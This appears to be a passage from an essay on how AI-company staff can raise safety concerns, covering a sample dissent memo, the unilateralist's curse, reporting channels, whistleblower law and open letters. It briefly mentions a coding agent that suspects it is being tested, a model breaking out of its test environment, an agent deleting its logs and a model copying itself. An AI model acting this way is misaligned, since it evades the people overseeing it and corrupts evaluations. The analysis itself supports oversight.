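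Resigning in protest can attract attention, but the employee loses access to new evidence and the company is left with one fewer sceptic. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes his accusation that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He could make this judgement about the industry's direction without proving that any one model was misaligned or releasing confidential documents.

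Lawmakers responded quickly. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. New York's City Council invited Coxon to testify in October while it considered its own bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). But by the end of September, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and most people who resign get far less attention than Coxon did.

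### A dissent memo for the coding agent

Suppose the product team wants to give the coding agent an employee's access on Monday, relying on the 200 clean trials described earlier. An evaluator who disagrees with the team could send this:

> We are deciding whether to give the coding agent an employee's access from Monday. Before testing, we agreed that the product team must show at least a 0.999 probability that the agent is aligned. I am not claiming that it is misaligned, but I don't think the team has met that standard. The most important claim is that the agent would have behaved just as well if it had never suspected a test. I don't accept this yet because the agent raised the possibility of a test in 60 of 200 trials, and we have not measured how it behaves when we suppress that suspicion. Our own estimates of the probability of alignment run from 0.98 to 0.9995. If I am wrong, engineers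 will wait about three weeks for full access, whereas at 0.98 the expected loss from deploying is about 19 times the benefit we hope for. I would change my mind if the agent, with its suspicion suppressed, passed three independently designed tests that our deliberately misaligned models fail at least 80% of the time. On Monday, we can let the agent suggest changes for engineers to make, which requires only a 0.909 probability of alignment. I would like a written answer by Friday and, if we go ahead, for this memo and the reasons to be attached to the approval.

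The third paragraph of the memo is the most important. A manager may well reply, "So you think it's dangerous?" If the evaluator then tries to prove that it is, they have accepted the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers could not meet.

The paragraph on what would change the evaluator's mind protects the team in turn. Without it, the evaluator could raise a new objection after every test. The team might also show that a requirement is unreasonable, for instance because nobody can yet reliably suppress the agent's suspicion. In that case the required evidence doesn't exist, and the agent should keep its narrower access.

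The evaluator should send the memo to the person who will make the decision and keep it within the company's systems. Keeping a copy in a private email account would give the company a reason to discipline the evaluator, regardless of the memo's argument.

### The risk of acting alone

An employee who is sure the company is making a mistake may be wrong. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call one form of this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take a step alone, the person who most overestimates its value is likely to take it, so the step happens more often than it should, even if everyone means well.

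Suppose 20 employees look at the evidence about an aligned model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If three of them have to agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 8%.

Both figures assume that the employees make their mistakes independently. If all 20 rely on the same faulty dashboard, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a false alarm is 5% under either rule. Agreement among three people who have read the same memo is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three who examined different logs.

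Requiring agreement also makes it easier to miss a real problem. Suppose the model's misalignment is hard to see, so each employee has only a 10% chance of noticing it. The table also includes a case in which four out of five employees who notice it say nothing.

| | One person is enough | Three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm about an aligned model | 64% | 8% |
| Alarm about a misaligned model | 88% | 32% |
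| The same, if only one in five who notice speaks up | 33% | 0.7% |

The last row is the usual reply to the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and his colleagues were thinking of people who are free to act on their honest opinion. Employees whose bonuses, shares and promotions depend on a release have strong reasons to keep quiet, which leads to too few warnings rather than too many. According to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Staff who see that happen may not bother with a second warning. If they are already this reluctant, requiring three of them to agree would suppress nearly every justified alarm.

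The two biases require different rules at different steps. If everyone speaks freely, an alarm from at least one of the 20 is only about 1.4 times as likely when the model is misaligned as when it is aligned, which is weak evidence but enough for an afternoon's review. Alarms from at least three are about 4.3 times as likely, which is a better reason to halt a deployment while people investigate. Before publishing anything, an employee should nearly always find someone who has seen different evidence and ask whether they agree.

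An information escrow could reduce both problems. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed it for complaints that people are afraid to be the first to make. Each employee would lodge a sealed concern with a trusted third party, who would open the file only when, say, three people had raised the same one. If this made everyone willing to report what they saw, the chance of three reports about the misaligned model would rise from 0.7% to 32%. The company would still need an ordinary channel for urgent reports, so that an employee who finds a model copying itself outside the company doesn't have to wait for two others to come forward.

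The unilateralist's curse also applies to deployment. If five companies could each release a similar dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release it. An executive who tells a worried employee not to act alone on an uncertain judgement may be about to do so themselves by releasing a model.

### Channels inside the companies

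Anthropic has a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In March 2026, it posted an updated version that adds reporting channels and lets employees inquire informally about a possible violation. The informal route is a useful addition because someone who suspects a breach often doesn't know enough to make a formal accusation.

AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reviewed what seems to be an earlier version of Anthropic's reporting policy. Staff could report anonymously through an outside company's software, and apparently so could research partners and evaluation organisations. But the policy covered only breaches of the scaling policy, leaving other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. This narrow scope matters more now that Anthropic has replaced several firm promises with recommendations, because an employee who thinks the evidence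 for a deployment is too weak may find that the company hasn't broken any rule.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, with an anonymous hotline and a promise not to retaliate. Its outside assessors may become another way for staff to raise concerns. Transluce, an AI research organisation, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will work on site for six weeks to examine the company's internal alignment tests. On-site assessors can hear things that a report leaves out, such as which test the evaluators dropped and why.

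Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but researchers told NPR that OpenAI's pilot falls far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot doesn't meet the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors, given that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

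Employees also need to know what they may tell the assessors. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports the allegation that they shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three denied mishandling sensitive information, and wrote in an open letter that the way OpenAI talked about the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that they had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

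Outsiders can't tell from these statements which side is right. The dispute can still discourage employees who had no part in it from speaking, because those who are unsure what they may disclose will probably say less than they're allowed to. A company that wants its assessors to learn from staff should publish a list of what employees may discuss with them, and promise in writing not to punish anyone for doing so.

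### What the law protects

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report violations of the law, and deploying a model on weak evidence of alignment usually isn't illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment, as happened in the Hugging Face breach, and told a government body. It is unclear whether any current law would protect that employee. Most state laws cover only reports of violations, though New York's is broader.

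California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

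SB 53's protections are fairly narrow. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A software engineer outside the risk team who sees the coding agent delete its logs isn't covered and has to rely on California's general law on reporting violations. The law also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper or an independent safety organisation.

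Staff can use the second ground for reporting more broadly than its wording suggests. SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding, so if the framework sets a standard of proof, an employee on the risk team can safely report that the evidence for a deployment was too weak. Without such a standard, the same concern would involve no breach of the law. Staff therefore have a strong reason to press for a precise standard, and the company's lawyers perhaps have a reason to prefer a vague one.

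Even a protected employee may struggle to prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. In such disputes, SB 53 requires the employee to show that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

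The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office runs a secure channel for anonymous reports. The directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true, even if it was wrong. Once someone shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected. The directive also protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have not acted in time or the danger is imminent. It is less clear how much the directive would help an employee in San Francisco who reported an American company to the AI Office.

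The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect private-sector staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest current proposal. The employee's belief would only have to be reasonable, and the bill would bar contract clauses that force disputes into private arbitration.

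In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so this gave the proposal its best chance. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing separate House and Senate committee versions of the bill in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Employees shouldn't count on the protections until a final version includes them and becomes law.

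Anyone thinking of taking a concern outside the company should first talk to a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, because an employee can be legally protected when sending a document to a regulator but fired for sending the same document to a journalist.

### Open letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that whistleblower laws didn't help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares at risk by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

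The signatories asked companies to drop such agreements, allow open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed, which fits the order of steps above, where publication comes last. All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests they thought signing openly was risky.

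Two years later, signing a letter had become much safer. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports on the launch of the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, which now has 1,171 signatories from the leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development.

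The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet or propose a standard of proof. A letter that the chief executive has also signed is weak evidence of whether staff would object to a particular deployment, but it can make objecting easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. An employee who knows that hundreds of colleagues share a worry, and that those colleagues know it too, takes less of a risk by mentioning it in a meeting.

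In September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Altman agreed. The company pauses and delays described above came that autumn. On 29 September, the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord with Donald Trump that committed them to internal controls and independent auditors. It is hard to say how much of this the statement caused, because Coxon's resignation and a series of incidents with AI agents came in between. The accord was voluntary and among American companies, so it was not the international effort the statement's signatories wanted.

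The promises to slow down also brought a legal problem. Lau and colleagues report that four paying subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. The courts have not yet decided whether that argument is valid. In the meantime, employees of different companies who want to press for a common standard of proof would do better to publish it, as the signatories did with their statement, than to agree on release dates in private.
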